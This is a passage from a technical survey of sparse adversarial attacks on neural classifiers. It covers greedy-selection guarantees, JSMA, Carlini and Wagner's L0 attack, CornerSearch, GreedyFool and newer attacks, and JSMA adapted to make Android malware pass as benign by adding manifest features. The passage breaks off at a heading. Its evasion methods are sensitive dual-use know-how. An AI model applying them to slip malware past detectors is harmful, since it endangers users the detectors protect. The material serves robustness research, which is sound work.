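The classical result comes from Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*. Goundan and Schulz (2007), in *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization*, list its conditions:

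1. Changing nothing gains nothing.
2. Adding a feature to the set never reduces the gain.
3. The gains show diminishing returns.
4. Each pick is the feature with the largest true gain at that point.

If G is the most that any k features can gain, then k greedy picks gain at least

[1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × G

This is 75% of G for two picks and 63.8% for 32. As k grows it falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

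The guarantee holds because each greedy pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to G. At any stage, adding the best set of k features to those already chosen would bring the gain to at least G. Under diminishing returns, the separate gains of these k features at that stage must sum to at least the gap, so one of them closes at least 1/k of it. The greedy pick does at least as well, leaving at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. In the three-feature example, two greedy picks gain 1.1 out of a possible 2.0, or 55%, which is below the guaranteed 75% because the third condition fails.

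No efficient method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum in general unless P = NP. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analyse searches that try every possible starting set of a given size and complete each one greedily. For 32 pixels, trying every possible first pixel raises the guarantee only from 63.8% to 64.9% and takes several hundred times as much computation on a digit image.

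The guarantee covers the gain from a fixed number of picks, but an attacker wants to cross the threshold for changing the class with as few picks as possible. If the best 32 pixels only just change the class, the 63.8% of their gain that greedy selection is guaranteed after 32 picks is not enough to change it. By the same argument, 96 picks are guaranteed to achieve 95% of that gain, which may still not be enough.

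### Which classifiers meet the conditions

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) looks for neural networks with diminishing returns. The attacker replaces words with close paraphrases to raise the target's output. The gain of a set of words is defined as the best result from replacing any subset of them, so the second condition holds automatically. It does not hold for JSMA, which leaves a pixel saturated even if that lowers the target's output.

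They state two theorems. The first covers a convolutional text classifier, which slides filters along the text and keeps each filter's highest response. It assumes that

- the classifier has no softmax and no dropout (random switching-off of units);
- the filters' windows do not overlap;
- all the output weights are zero or positive;
- no allowed replacement lowers any filter's response.

A new word then matters to a filter only if it beats the highest response so far, and that gets harder as the attacker replaces more words. The second theorem covers a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and has a single hidden unit. Its weights must be positive, and its activation function must never decrease and never get steeper, which rules out ReLU.

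The first theorem is false as stated if a word has more than one possible replacement. A counterexample uses three filters with output weights of 1 and no initial response. Word A has two possible replacements, one that triggers filters 1 and 2 and another that triggers filter 3. Replacing word B can trigger filter 1, and replacing word C can trigger filter 2. Replacing A alone gives a best output of 2, and adding B leaves it at 2. Replacing A and C also gives 2, but adding B raises the output to 3, because A can then trigger filter 3 instead. B adds more to the larger set, so returns are not diminishing. The published proof mistakenly treats a difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences.

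The theorem can also fail when a window covers several words. Two replacements in the same window may each be too weak to raise the filter's response there above its highest response elsewhere in the text, but strong enough to do so together. The theorem holds when each word has only one replacement and each window covers a single word. If windows cover single words but words have several replacements, the guarantee is weaker. Goundan and Schulz cite a 1978 result that greedy selection gets at least half of the best gain under rules such as "one replacement per word".

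Neither theorem covers the networks that Lei and colleagues attacked. Their convolutional network used 5% dropout during the attack, and their recurrent one had 512 hidden units. They also did not measure how far the greedy attacks fell short of the best possible ones.

Later work replaces diminishing returns with a weaker condition. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) uses the submodularity ratio γ, which comes from earlier work on regression. To find γ, divide the sum of the features' separate gains by their joint gain, and take the smallest result over all relevant sets. Returns diminish when γ is at least 1, but even with a smaller γ, greedy selection by true gains gets at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain. In the three-feature example, γ is (0.5 + 0.5)/2.0 = 0.5, which guarantees 39%, and greedy selection got 55%.

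In *AdvCat*, Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022) apply this idea to classifiers with categorical inputs, such as system logs. They call the earlier requirement of non-negative weights "an unrealistic setting" and require only that the classifier be smooth. But smoothness alone doesn't make γ large. Rounding off the corner of the ReLU unit above makes the function smooth but leaves γ near 0.5, and γ would be close to zero in the version with 150 small features.

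Even with a perfect ratio (γ = 1), the guarantee in their setting is weak. If the best attack only just succeeds, their bound still allows the greedy attack to leave the true class 0.37 ahead in probability.

### Greedy error and slope error

JSMA makes two kinds of error. Greedy error comes from taking the best next feature without planning ahead, and it occurs even when the attacker knows every gain exactly. Slope error comes from using the local derivative to estimate a gain instead of changing the feature and measuring the result. The classical guarantee limits only greedy error, because its fourth condition requires true gains.

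The three-feature example contains only greedy error, since each feature's initial slope correctly predicts its gain when changed alone. In the reverse case, the only error comes from the slopes. Suppose gains add exactly and the attacker needs a total gain of 1.0. Features A and B have an initial slope of 1 but level off early, so saturating either one gains only 0.2. Features C and D have a constant slope of 0.5 and gain 0.5 each. Greedy selection by measured gains takes C and D, which is optimal. Selection by slope takes A and B first, so it has to change all four features.

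Lei and colleagues show that if an attacker replaces the classifier with its linear approximation at the original input, the problem becomes additive and easy to solve exactly. Ranking all features once, by slope times how far each feature can change, then gives the best solution for the approximation, but that solution may be poor for the real network. Recomputing the Jacobian in each round, as JSMA does, reduces the approximation error but does not remove it.

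Goundan and Schulz show how the guarantee weakens when the picks are imprecise. If every pick achieves at least 1/α of the largest available gain, the guaranteed share becomes 1 − e^(−1/α). This share is 39% if each pick is at least half as good as the best one, and under 10% if each is at least a tenth as good.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a slope-error bound that can be used to estimate α. If each predicted gain is within λ/2 of the true gain, the feature with the highest predicted gain has a true gain within λ of the best. When the best gain is 2λ, the chosen feature achieves at least half of it. Once the best gain falls to λ, the chosen feature may gain nothing, so the guarantee no longer holds. This is most likely late in an attack, after the strongest pixels have been changed. The calculation also assumes that the attack ranks features by predicted gain,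 whereas JSMA ranks them by the product of alpha and beta.

Elenberg and colleagues do have a guarantee for choosing by slope, but for a different problem. They select k features for a statistical model and compare three rules:

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| Rank the features once by their separate gains | γ/k |
| Repeatedly add the feature with the steepest slope | 1 − e^(−m/M) |
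| Repeatedly add the feature with the largest measured gain | 1 − e^(−γ) |

Here m and M are lower and upper limits on how sharply the objective curves. The second rule, orthogonal matching pursuit, resembles JSMA, but its guarantee needs an objective with a single peak that curves downwards throughout the relevant region, and a neural network's output generally lacks that shape. Orthogonal matching pursuit also readjusts all the chosen features after each addition, while JSMA never readjusts a saturated pixel.

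Experiments by Lei and colleagues suggest that slope error can be large. The experiments compared three ways of choosing word replacements to attack the convolutional network, with up to 20% of the words replaced. The combined method uses gradients to pick five words, then measures every combination of their replacements.

| Success rate | Slopes only | Measured gains, one word at a time | Combined |
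|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

Choosing features by measured gain succeeded at least twice as often as choosing them by slope on every dataset. Lei and colleagues point out that a synonym can lie far from the original word in the network's numerical representation, so the local slope poorly predicts the effect of swapping them. The same problem arises when an attack saturates a pixel.

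The combined method did better still and took about a quarter as long as measuring one word at a time. It may have done better because testing words together catches interactions between them. Lei and colleagues suggest that random dropout hides the small effect of a single word. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, also use the gradient only to shortlist changes, which they then try on the classifier. They prove a performance bound for smooth classifiers, but the search method behind it relies on the benefit of changing each feature staying stable, which they acknowledge they support only with experiments.

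### Measured distances from the optimum

Few experiments compare a fast search with the true minimum, because finding the minimum takes so much computation. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) made this comparison for a detector of automated Twitter accounts in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*. They divided most account features into 20 ranges and counted each move to a neighbouring range as one change. An exact search showed that disguising a bot took 2.2 changes on average, or 3.9 if the detector had to be at least 75% confident that the account was human.

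Faster searches with much weaker guarantees found the minimum number of changes every time in the basic attack. In the high-confidence attack, they needed at most 1.2 times the minimum. A search guided by random numbers needed up to 11 times as many changes.

These results are encouraging but come from an easy case. The detector was linear, the attacks were short, and the searches kept alternatives to return to, which JSMA does not. Kulynych and colleagues also attacked a non-linear detector, using a linear approximation to guide the search, and again found the minimum every time.

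For image networks, *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) computes lower and upper bounds on the number of pixels an attack must change. When the bounds are equal, they give the exact minimum. Like other exact methods, this approach becomes impractical beyond small sets of pixels.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that greedy selection reached an objective value similar to that of projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10. The test used small changes across the whole image, and neither method guarantees finding the optimum.

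Recent greedy attacks mostly measure the gain from each change, but their guarantees are limited. *GreedyPixel* (2025) tests pixels one by one and guarantees a coordinate-wise optimum, where changing any single pixel would not improve the result. If two pixels help only when changed together, the unaltered image can already be such an optimum.

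## Later greedy searches that test or undo their choices

JSMA picks pixels by their slopes and never removes one from its selection. Three later attacks each change part of this method. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts with the set of all pixels free to change, then removes pixels from that set. CornerSearch changes each pixel and measures the effect instead of predicting it from a slope. GreedyFool adds pixels by slope, as JSMA does, and then removes any that are unnecessary. All three changed far fewer pixels than JSMA in their designers' tests, but newer attacks have since outperformed them.

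### Starting with every pixel and removing the least useful

The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner repeatedly runs their L2 attack, which looks for the shortest change that reaches the target class:

1. Allow every pixel to change.
2. Run the L2 attack on the allowed pixels. This gives a change δᵢ for each pixel i.
3. At the altered image, compute gᵢ, the derivative of the attack's loss with respect to pixel i.
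4. Return the pixel that contributes least, judged by gᵢ × δᵢ, to its original value and freeze it there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last successful image.

The paper's explanation makes clear that the rule is meant to pick the pixel that contributes least. The published formula picks the smallest value of gᵢ × δᵢ, which, read literally, would be the most helpful pixel, because a helpful change lowers the loss and makes the product negative. A simpler rule, freezing the pixel with the smallest change, left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

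The attack can revise the values of all unfrozen pixels in every round, whereas JSMA never readjusts a saturated pixel. Working backwards also helps with features that are useful only together. In the earlier three-feature example, greedy addition changes all three features, although changing features 1 and 2 would be enough. With that example's ReLU formula, the shortest successful change moves features 1 and 2 by about 0.77 each and feature 3 by about 0.31. Their contributions are about 1.16, 1.16 and 0.19, so the attack freezes feature 3 and succeeds by changing only the other two.

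Removing a pixel can also be a mistake, because a frozen pixel is never restored. The attack may freeze a pixel because several others currently have the same effect, even though that pixel could have replaced all of them. Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as minimal but possibly not the smallest. It may not even be minimal, because the attack stops when it fails without the lowest-ranked pixel and does not try removing the others.

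The attack needs white-box access and a new L2 search in every round. Starting each search from the previous solution makes the whole attack about as fast as one L2 run on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but much slower on ImageNet. In the comparisons described earlier, it is from 2 to at least 54 times slower than JSMA.

Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, with no limit on the number of changes. Every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

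| Average number changed | MNIST, random target | MNIST, hardest target | CIFAR-10, random target | CIFAR-10, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 16 | 33 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-F | 45 | 100 | 110 | 240 |
| JSMA-Z | 56 | 180 | 58 | 150 |

The L0 attack changed about a third as many pixels as the better version of JSMA on MNIST, and between a quarter and a sixth as many on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it always reached its target, changing an average of 48 pixels for the easiest class, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest.

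They also repeated the 2015 test on a blank image, in which JSMA had drawn recognisable versions of 0, 2, 3 and 5. The L0 attack made the network classify the image as each target digit without drawing anything recognisable. This weakens the 2015 argument that JSMA's drawings show it finds the features that define a class.

### Measuring single pixels before combining them

Croce and Hein introduced CornerSearch in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. It needs the network's class scores but not its weights or derivatives:

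1. Change each pixel of the original image, one at a time, to every extreme value. A grey-scale pixel becomes black or white. A colour pixel takes each of the eight combinations of zero or full red, green and blue, which are the corners of the colour cube.
2. Classify every altered image, and stop if one pixel is enough to change the class.
3. For each wrong class, rank the one-pixel changes by that class's score minus the original class's score. Make one further ranking by the score of whichever wrong class does best.
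4. Draw k changes at random from the top N of a ranking, apply them together to the original image and classify the result. Do this 1,000 times for each ranking, starting with k = 2.
5. Raise k by one and repeat step 4, until the class changes or k reaches its limit.

The draw favours changes near the top of the list. The change in position i has probability (2N − 2i + 1)/N². With N = 100, the value in the main tests, the attack draws the first change 199 times as often as the last.

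CornerSearch does not commit to any pixel, since it applies each combination to the original image. It also avoids slope error in the ranking. But it ranks pixels by their individual effects on the original image and never updates that ranking. Consider again the case where two features gain 1.5 or more together but nothing alone, while 150 others gain 0.01 each. The top 100 would exclude the two useful features, and its members would gain only 1.0 in total. CornerSearch would therefore fail, whereas ordinary greedy selection would eventually succeed by changing all 150.

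Measuring takes many forward passes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the first step classifies 8,192 altered versions, and sampling can add 490,000 more with ten rankings and a limit of 50 pixels. For a 224-by-224 photograph, the first step classifies 401,408. The attack can process these images in large batches, which was one reason Croce and Hein preferred sampling to repeating the full measurement after each choice.

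They compared it with other attacks on the first 1,000 test images, using the convolutional architecture Network in Network. SparseFool, by Modas and colleagues, uses gradients to compute a flat approximation of the boundary between classes.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST median pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | 97.38% | 7 | 99.56% | 2 |
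| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| JSMA | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |

The comparison probably exaggerates CornerSearch's lead over the last two attacks. In Carlini and Wagner's own MNIST tests, their attack changed an average of 8.5 pixels when aiming for the easiest target class, and JSMA changed an average of 17 to 20. If the comparison gave these attacks random or fixed targets, that would explain part of the difference, because CornerSearch accepts any wrong class.

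On a nine-class version of ImageNet, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool. It succeeded on 93.26% of 89 photographs, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them and ran about 55 times faster. The later paper *Sparse-PGD* reports that CornerSearch took 604 minutes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 36 seconds per image, and nearly a week for each run on larger photographs.

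### Adding pixels and then removing them

GreedyFool, which Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) named in the title of their paper, *GreedyFool*, has an increasing stage and a reducing stage. It uses the margin, meaning the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. The increasing stage works as follows:

1. Compute the derivative of the margin for every pixel.
2. Multiply it by a weight between 0 and 1 that is lower where a change would be easier to see.
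3. Add the pixel with the largest result to the selected set.
4. Move all the selected pixels in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeat until the class changes.

The reducing stage then tests whether the attack needs each selected pixel:

1. Restore the pixel with the smallest change to its original value.
2. Rescale the remaining changes to a range of sizes and classify the results.
3. If any of these images still fools the network, leave the pixel out. If none does, put it back and mark it as necessary.
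4. Continue until every remaining pixel has the mark.

The attack can therefore revise both the values and the locations it chose. However, once it marks a pixel as necessary, it does not retest that pixel after removing others, and it never swaps a selected pixel for an unselected one.

GreedyFool needs white-box access. It also needs a separate network, trained on the same kind of image, to produce the visibility weights. That network learns to place noise where a rival network cannot detect it. The 30% of pixels where changes are most visible get a weight of zero, so the attack cannot select them.

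Dong and colleagues measured each part's contribution on ImageNet, limiting changes to 10 steps on the 256-step brightness scale. Without visibility weights, the reducing stage cut the average number of changed pixels from 537 to 427. About a fifth of the pixels chosen by greedy addition were unnecessary once the attack could rescale the rest. Adding the weights raised the final average to 552 but made the altered images harder to detect. A network trained to recognise them was right 67.9% of the time instead of 75.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

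The comparison with JSMA used 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Any wrong class counted as a success, and there was no limit on how much a pixel could change. PGD₀, another attack from Croce and Hein, takes gradient steps on the whole image and after each step keeps only the changes to a fixed number of pixels.

| Attack | Median pixels | Success within 5 pixels | Within 10 | Within 20 | Seconds per image |
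|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 4 | 56.26% | 79.30% | 95.77% | 0.114 |
| PGD₀ | – | 50.93% | 75.46% | 93.73% | 0.169 |
| SparseFool | 13 | 23.88% | 43.10% | 69.32% | 0.291 |
| JSMA | 13 | 23.59% | 42.06% | 67.84% | 1.192 |

GreedyFool changed less than a third as many pixels as JSMA and ran about ten times faster, not counting the time to train the visibility network. It outperformed PGD₀ by a small margin, except when only one pixel could change, where PGD₀ did slightly better. On ImageNet, where Dong and colleagues found JSMA too slow to test, GreedyFool changed a median of 27 pixels, compared with 80.5 for SparseFool.

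JSMA's median of 13 is well below the 47 that Croce and Hein reported for the same network design and dataset. Dong and colleagues used the Foolbox implementation, while Croce and Hein used CleverHans. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit on passes through the network. They found that versions of the same attack could give significantly different results, and identified five programming errors.

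### Pixels and colour channels

Comparisons between these attacks also depend on the unit each paper uses to count changes. The unit is a pixel for Carlini and Wagner's attack, CornerSearch and GreedyFool, and a colour channel for JSMA and VFGA, the successor to JSMA by Césaire and colleagues that tries several random step sizes. Changing n channels changes at least n/3 pixels and at most n.

GreedyFool's ImageNet results show the effect of counting channels instead of pixels. Its designers reported a median of 27 pixels on the Inception v3 network. Césaire and colleagues ran it on the same type of network, counted channels, and got a median of 79, almost three times as many. The change in counting explains the averages less well, since they rose only from 62 to 86. This may be because the two tests used different photographs.

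Whether changes are counted in channels or pixels can decide which attack looks better. On a CIFAR-10 network, Césaire and colleagues compared VFGA with Sparse-RS, which swaps pixels at random and keeps a swap only if it helps. Sparse-RS needed a budget of 10 pixels to succeed on every image and changed 29.8 channels on average, while VFGA changed 17.0. But 17 channels could lie in anywhere from 6 to 17 pixels, so VFGA might do worse than Sparse-RS if the count were in pixels.

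Counting JSMA's changes in pixels instead of channels might not improve its results much. JSMA picks channels separately, so many of its changes probably fall in different pixels. An attack designed for pixel counts would also change the other two channels of each chosen pixel, since this doesn't raise the count.

### How far greedy attacks trail newer ones

Recent comparisons leave JSMA out, but they include VFGA and CornerSearch. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, compared VFGA with an attack that makes the L0 distance differentiable. σ-zero replaces the count of changed features with

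Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

and follows the gradient, while setting the smallest changes back to zero. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09, so the sum is close to a true count but still has a slope. The table gives the median number of channels each attack changed to reach any wrong class.

| Network | VFGA | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 14 | 5 |
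| ImageNet, three robustly trained | 12, 31 and 66 | 3, 13 and 23 |
| CIFAR-10, four robustly trained | 24, 34, 51 and 28 | 11, 15, 32 and 20 |
| MNIST, two robustly trained | 27 and 57 | 16 and 9 |

VFGA changed 2.8 times as many channels on the ordinary network and between 1.4 and 6.3 times as many on the robustly trained ones, so robust training did not consistently widen the gap. VFGA was sometimes faster on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card at σ-zero's batch size, so Cinà and colleagues reran it with smaller batches.

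*Sparse-PGD* compares CornerSearch with sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which runs two versions of the Sparse-PGD attack and then Sparse-RS, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The Sparse-PGD attack uses gradients to adjust both which pixels it changes and their values. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each network still classified correctly when the attack could change 20 pixels.

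| Training | CornerSearch | sAA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Against small changes to every pixel (L∞), four networks | 26.7–33.1% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against changes of limited L2 length, four networks | 30.4–43.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against sparse changes, using Sparse-PGD, two networks | 52.1% and 69.9% | 36.2% and 61.7% |

Changing 20 pixels is enough for both attacks to make the ordinary network misclassify almost every image, so the test cannot show much difference between them. On most robustly trained networks, an evaluator who relied on CornerSearch would greatly overestimate resistance to sparse changes. The CornerSearch figures come from 1,000 images and the others from the whole test set, but sampling error cannot explain gaps this large.

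The two networks trained with Sparse-PGD are a partial exception. On these, CornerSearch still trailed the full combination but did better than Sparse-PGD alone, which left at least 75.3% of images correctly classified on one network and 81.7% on the other. Measuring the effects of pixel changes seems to help most where the gradient predicts them poorly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* supports this explanation. It compares the predicted and true effects of adding pixels partway through an attack, and finds that on these two networks the gradient tends to rank pixels in the reverse order of their true effects.

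Predictions were poor on other networks too. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robustly trained models, the correlation between predicted and true effects was only 0.10 to 0.28. On two robustly trained ImageNet networks, the 0.1% of pixels predicted to help the attack most made it worse on average. JSMA depends on the same kind of prediction, though its first choices may be more reliable because it makes them on an unaltered image.

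The gradient was much better at identifying which pixels to remove than which to add. On four robustly trained ImageNet networks, its rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions. Carlini and Wagner used essentially the same removal score to choose which pixel to freeze, so by removing pixels instead of adding them, they may have avoided the task for which the gradient is least reliable.

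The attack built on these measurements, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses gradients to suggest swaps and accepts a swap only if the loss improves. In November 2026 it came within one percentage point of sAA or beat it in 17 of 18 tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than sAA's attacks run in full. When GRS accepted every suggested swap untested, it failed on 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images. A leading attack thus still accepts changes greedily, but it bases each choice on measured loss and can exchange any pixel later.

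How the newer attacks rank against one another is less clear. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat Sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and PGD₀ in 17 of 18 comparisons. *Propose with the Gradient* reports that σ-zero and PGD₀ left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as sAA on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 networks. σ-zero minimises the number of changed channels, while the second test set a fixed limit on changed pixels. Cinà and colleagues gave the gradient attacks 1,000 steps in their main tests, whereas sAA runs each of its attacks for 10,000 and combines their successes.

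Sparse attacks may not even need gradients. *RLGPA* (2026) reports that an attack using only the network's predicted label achieves sparsity comparable to that of σ-zero and PGD₀.

### What a failed JSMA run is worth

JSMA is now used mainly as a baseline and a source of test examples. Gao and colleagues compared their faster version against it in 2025, and Morimoto and colleagues used it in 2026 to produce images for testing a method that recovers the original label. Researchers also still apply it to data other than images, such as readings from industrial control systems. Newer attacks are a better choice for testing a defence against sparse changes to images. *USAD* (2026), for example, tests its detector of adversarial images with Sparse-PGD at budgets from 10 to 100 pixels.

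A successful JSMA run proves that an adversarial example exists within the number of features it changed, but a failed run is only weak evidence that none exists. In the CIFAR-10 test by Dong and colleagues, JSMA failed on 32.16% of images when it could change 20 pixels, while GreedyFool failed on 4.23%. Even if JSMA also failed on every image that GreedyFool could not break, 87% of JSMA's failures were on images that GreedyFool could break within the same budget, and the figure is 64% at 10 pixels.

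These numbers come from one ordinary network, where neither vanishing gradients nor robust training made the search harder. On defensively distilled networks, Carlini and Wagner report that both JSMA-F and JSMA-Z fail, while their own L0 attack always succeeds. Wiyatno and Xu also found that JSMA-F fails, but in their tests JSMA-Z succeeded on nearly every image. A low JSMA success rate therefore does not show that a network is robust, since the network may defeat only this particular search.

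The failure of a stronger attack is better evidence of robustness, especially if the attack measures the loss as well as following gradients, but it is still not proof. GRS was significantly stronger than sAA, the combination of attacks that researchers had treated as the standard, in 8 of its 18 tests, so even sAA had overestimated robustness. Proof requires exact verification, which has so far handled changes to only about six pixels on small networks.

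## Adding features to fool malware classifiers

Many malware classifiers represent a program as a long list of yes/no features, such as whether it requests a particular permission. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted JSMA to such lists. Their attack adds at most 20 features, one at a time, and never removes any. They tested it on 35 neural networks that detect malicious Android applications. Depending on the network, the attack made 35% to 84% of the previously detected malware pass as benign.

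### From application to feature list

Static analysis examines a program's files without running it. Grosse and colleagues used DREBIN, a collection of static features from 129,013 Android applications, of which 5,560 are malicious. Network addresses (310,447) and application components (218,951) account for 97% of DREBIN's 545,333 features, which fall into eight groups. Each application becomes a vector with a 1 for every feature it has and a 0 for every other feature.

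These vectors are almost empty. The average application has 48 features and the average malicious one has 62, so an attacker who can only add features can still choose from nearly the whole list.

Yes/no features suit greedy L0 search because they can only flip. The attacker only chooses which features to flip, and the L0 distance is the number of flips. On an image, the attacker also has to decide how far to move each pixel. Trying every combination of flips is still infeasible. Grosse and colleagues allowed additions from about 233,700 features, and there are roughly 10⁸⁹ ways to choose 20 of them.

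Adding features can be enough to fool these networks. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *More Is Never Less* that each unit in the first layer sums the weights of the features present. Features typical of benign applications can therefore cancel malicious evidence that is still there. Lowd and Meek exploited the same weakness in spam filters more than twenty years ago by adding words common in legitimate email. Herzog and colleagues still describe static feature lists as state of the art, although later detectors usually keep about 10,000 of DREBIN's features.

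### The greedy attack

Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the benign probability with respect to every feature.
2. Among the features that the application lacks and the attacker may add, find the one with the largest derivative.
3. If that derivative is not positive, give up.
4. Otherwise set the feature to 1 and classify the new vector.

The loop ends when the network outputs "benign" or the attack has added 20 features. To avoid disturbing the program's behaviour, Grosse and colleagues allowed only features from the manifest, the file where an application declares its components and permissions.

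Since the benign and malicious probabilities sum to one, the derivative of the benign probability alone ranks features in the same order as the full saliency score. The attack therefore needs only one backward pass per round and doesn't have to search through about 27 billion pairs of features.

Grosse and colleagues set the limit at 20 added features so that an average application would still have an ordinary number of features afterwards. The average malicious application has 62 features, so adding 20 keeps it just under the upper quartile of 83 for malicious applications. Across all applications, the average is 48, and adding 20 would exceed the upper quartile of 61, but the attack alters only malicious ones.

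### Results on DREBIN

The 35 networks had one to four hidden layers. Grosse and colleagues also varied the share of malware in each training batch because malware makes up only 4% of the collection. The success rate counts only malware that the network detected before the attack. The table shows seven of the networks.

| Units in each hidden layer | Malware in training batches | Accuracy | Benign applications flagged | Attack success | Average features added |
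|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 50% | 94.75% | 5.11% | 84.05% | 11.48 |
| 200 | 40% | 97.83% | 1.86% | 81.89% | 11.52 |
| 200, 200 | 10% | 98.92% | 0.32% | 78.28% | 10.99 |
| 200, 200 | 50% | 95.93% | 3.96% | 69.35% | 13.47 |
| 200, 200 | 30% | 98.35% | 1.29% | 63.08% | 14.52 |
| 50, 50 | 50% | 93.82% | 6.11% | 40.97% | 17.64 |
| 200, 10 | 40% | 93.95% | 5.82% | 35.31% | 17.79 |

The median success rate over all 35 networks was about 65%. Grosse and colleagues give a minimum of 50% in their text, for the design with layers of 200 and 10 units, but that figure fits only one of the three networks they trained with this design. The other two had success rates of 35% and 37%.

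The three networks that kept the attack's success rate below half were also among the four least accurate. All three were less accurate on DREBIN than labelling every application benign, which would be right 95.7% of the time. They flagged about 6% or 7% of benign applications as malicious, so their resistance may come partly from a general tendency to classify applications as malicious, which means the attack has to shift their output further.

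Grosse and colleagues report that more malware in the training batches generally made a network harder to fool, but their results support this only up to a malware share of 40%. Raising the share from 30% to 40% lowered the attack's success rate in seven of eight designs, while raising it from 40% to 50% increased the success rate in six of nine.

They expected lower success rates than the 97% that JSMA had achieved on digits, because malware is a harder setting. But the rates aren't directly comparable, because the digit attack could change 112 of 784 features (14%), while the malware attack could change only 20 of 545,333 (0.004%).

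The conference version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), gives a narrower range of success rates, 63% to 69%, because it covers only the design with two layers of 200 units, trained with 30%, 40% and 50% malware. These rates match those in the 2016 table.

It also reports that, across all the altered applications, the attack used only 89 different features, or about 0.04% of those it could have added. (The paper prints 0.0004%, without converting the fraction to a percentage.) About a quarter of the 89 appeared in more than 1,000 altered applications each, and for each network the attack added one feature to more than 80% of the malware. The ranking of features therefore seems to depend much more on the network than on the application, and a fixed list might have done nearly as well as recomputing the derivatives in every round.

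### When the slope at 0 misjudges the jump to 1

The slope at 0 can be a poor estimate of the effect of adding a yes/no feature, because the feature can only jump from 0 to 1. In a minimal example from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, a ReLU unit's output rises by 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but the computed derivative at 0 is 0.

The opposite error is the one seen earlier, where an effect starts steeply and then levels off. Both can occur in the same attack. Suppose an application lacks three features, A, B and C, whose contributions to the benign score add up. If x is the value of a feature, their contributions are as follows:

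| Feature | Contribution | Slope at 0 | True gain from 0 to 1 | Average slope at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | min(x, 0.3) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | max(0, 2x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |

The slope at 0 ranks the features in exactly the wrong order. If the attacker needs a gain of 0.9, adding C alone would be enough. The greedy attack adds A and then B, for a total of 0.8, and then stops because C, the only remaining feature, has a slope of zero.

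Averaging the slope over several values between 0 and 1 puts the features in the right order. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's outputs that *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* adapts to attacks. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at [x′ + a(x − x′)] da

The integral averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input. A program approximates it by averaging the derivative at evenly spaced points, such as 20, along that line. The attack uses an all-ones baseline to score additions and an all-zeros baseline to score removals.

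The tests used graphs such as citation networks, in which the classifier predicts a paper's topic from yes/no features that record which words it contains and which other papers it is linked to. The researchers attacked 100 random items in each of three graphs and counted how many the classifier still got right.

| Items still classified correctly | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA with ordinary derivatives | 4% | 6% | 4% |
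| JSMA with integrated gradients | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Ordinary derivatives already fooled the classifier on at least 94% of items, and integrated gradients removed most of the remaining failures. On a single example graph, the researchers also removed each link in turn and measured the true effect. In a visual comparison, integrated gradients agreed closely with these measurements, while ordinary derivatives gave almost every link some importance, even though most had little effect.

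### What integrated gradients leave out

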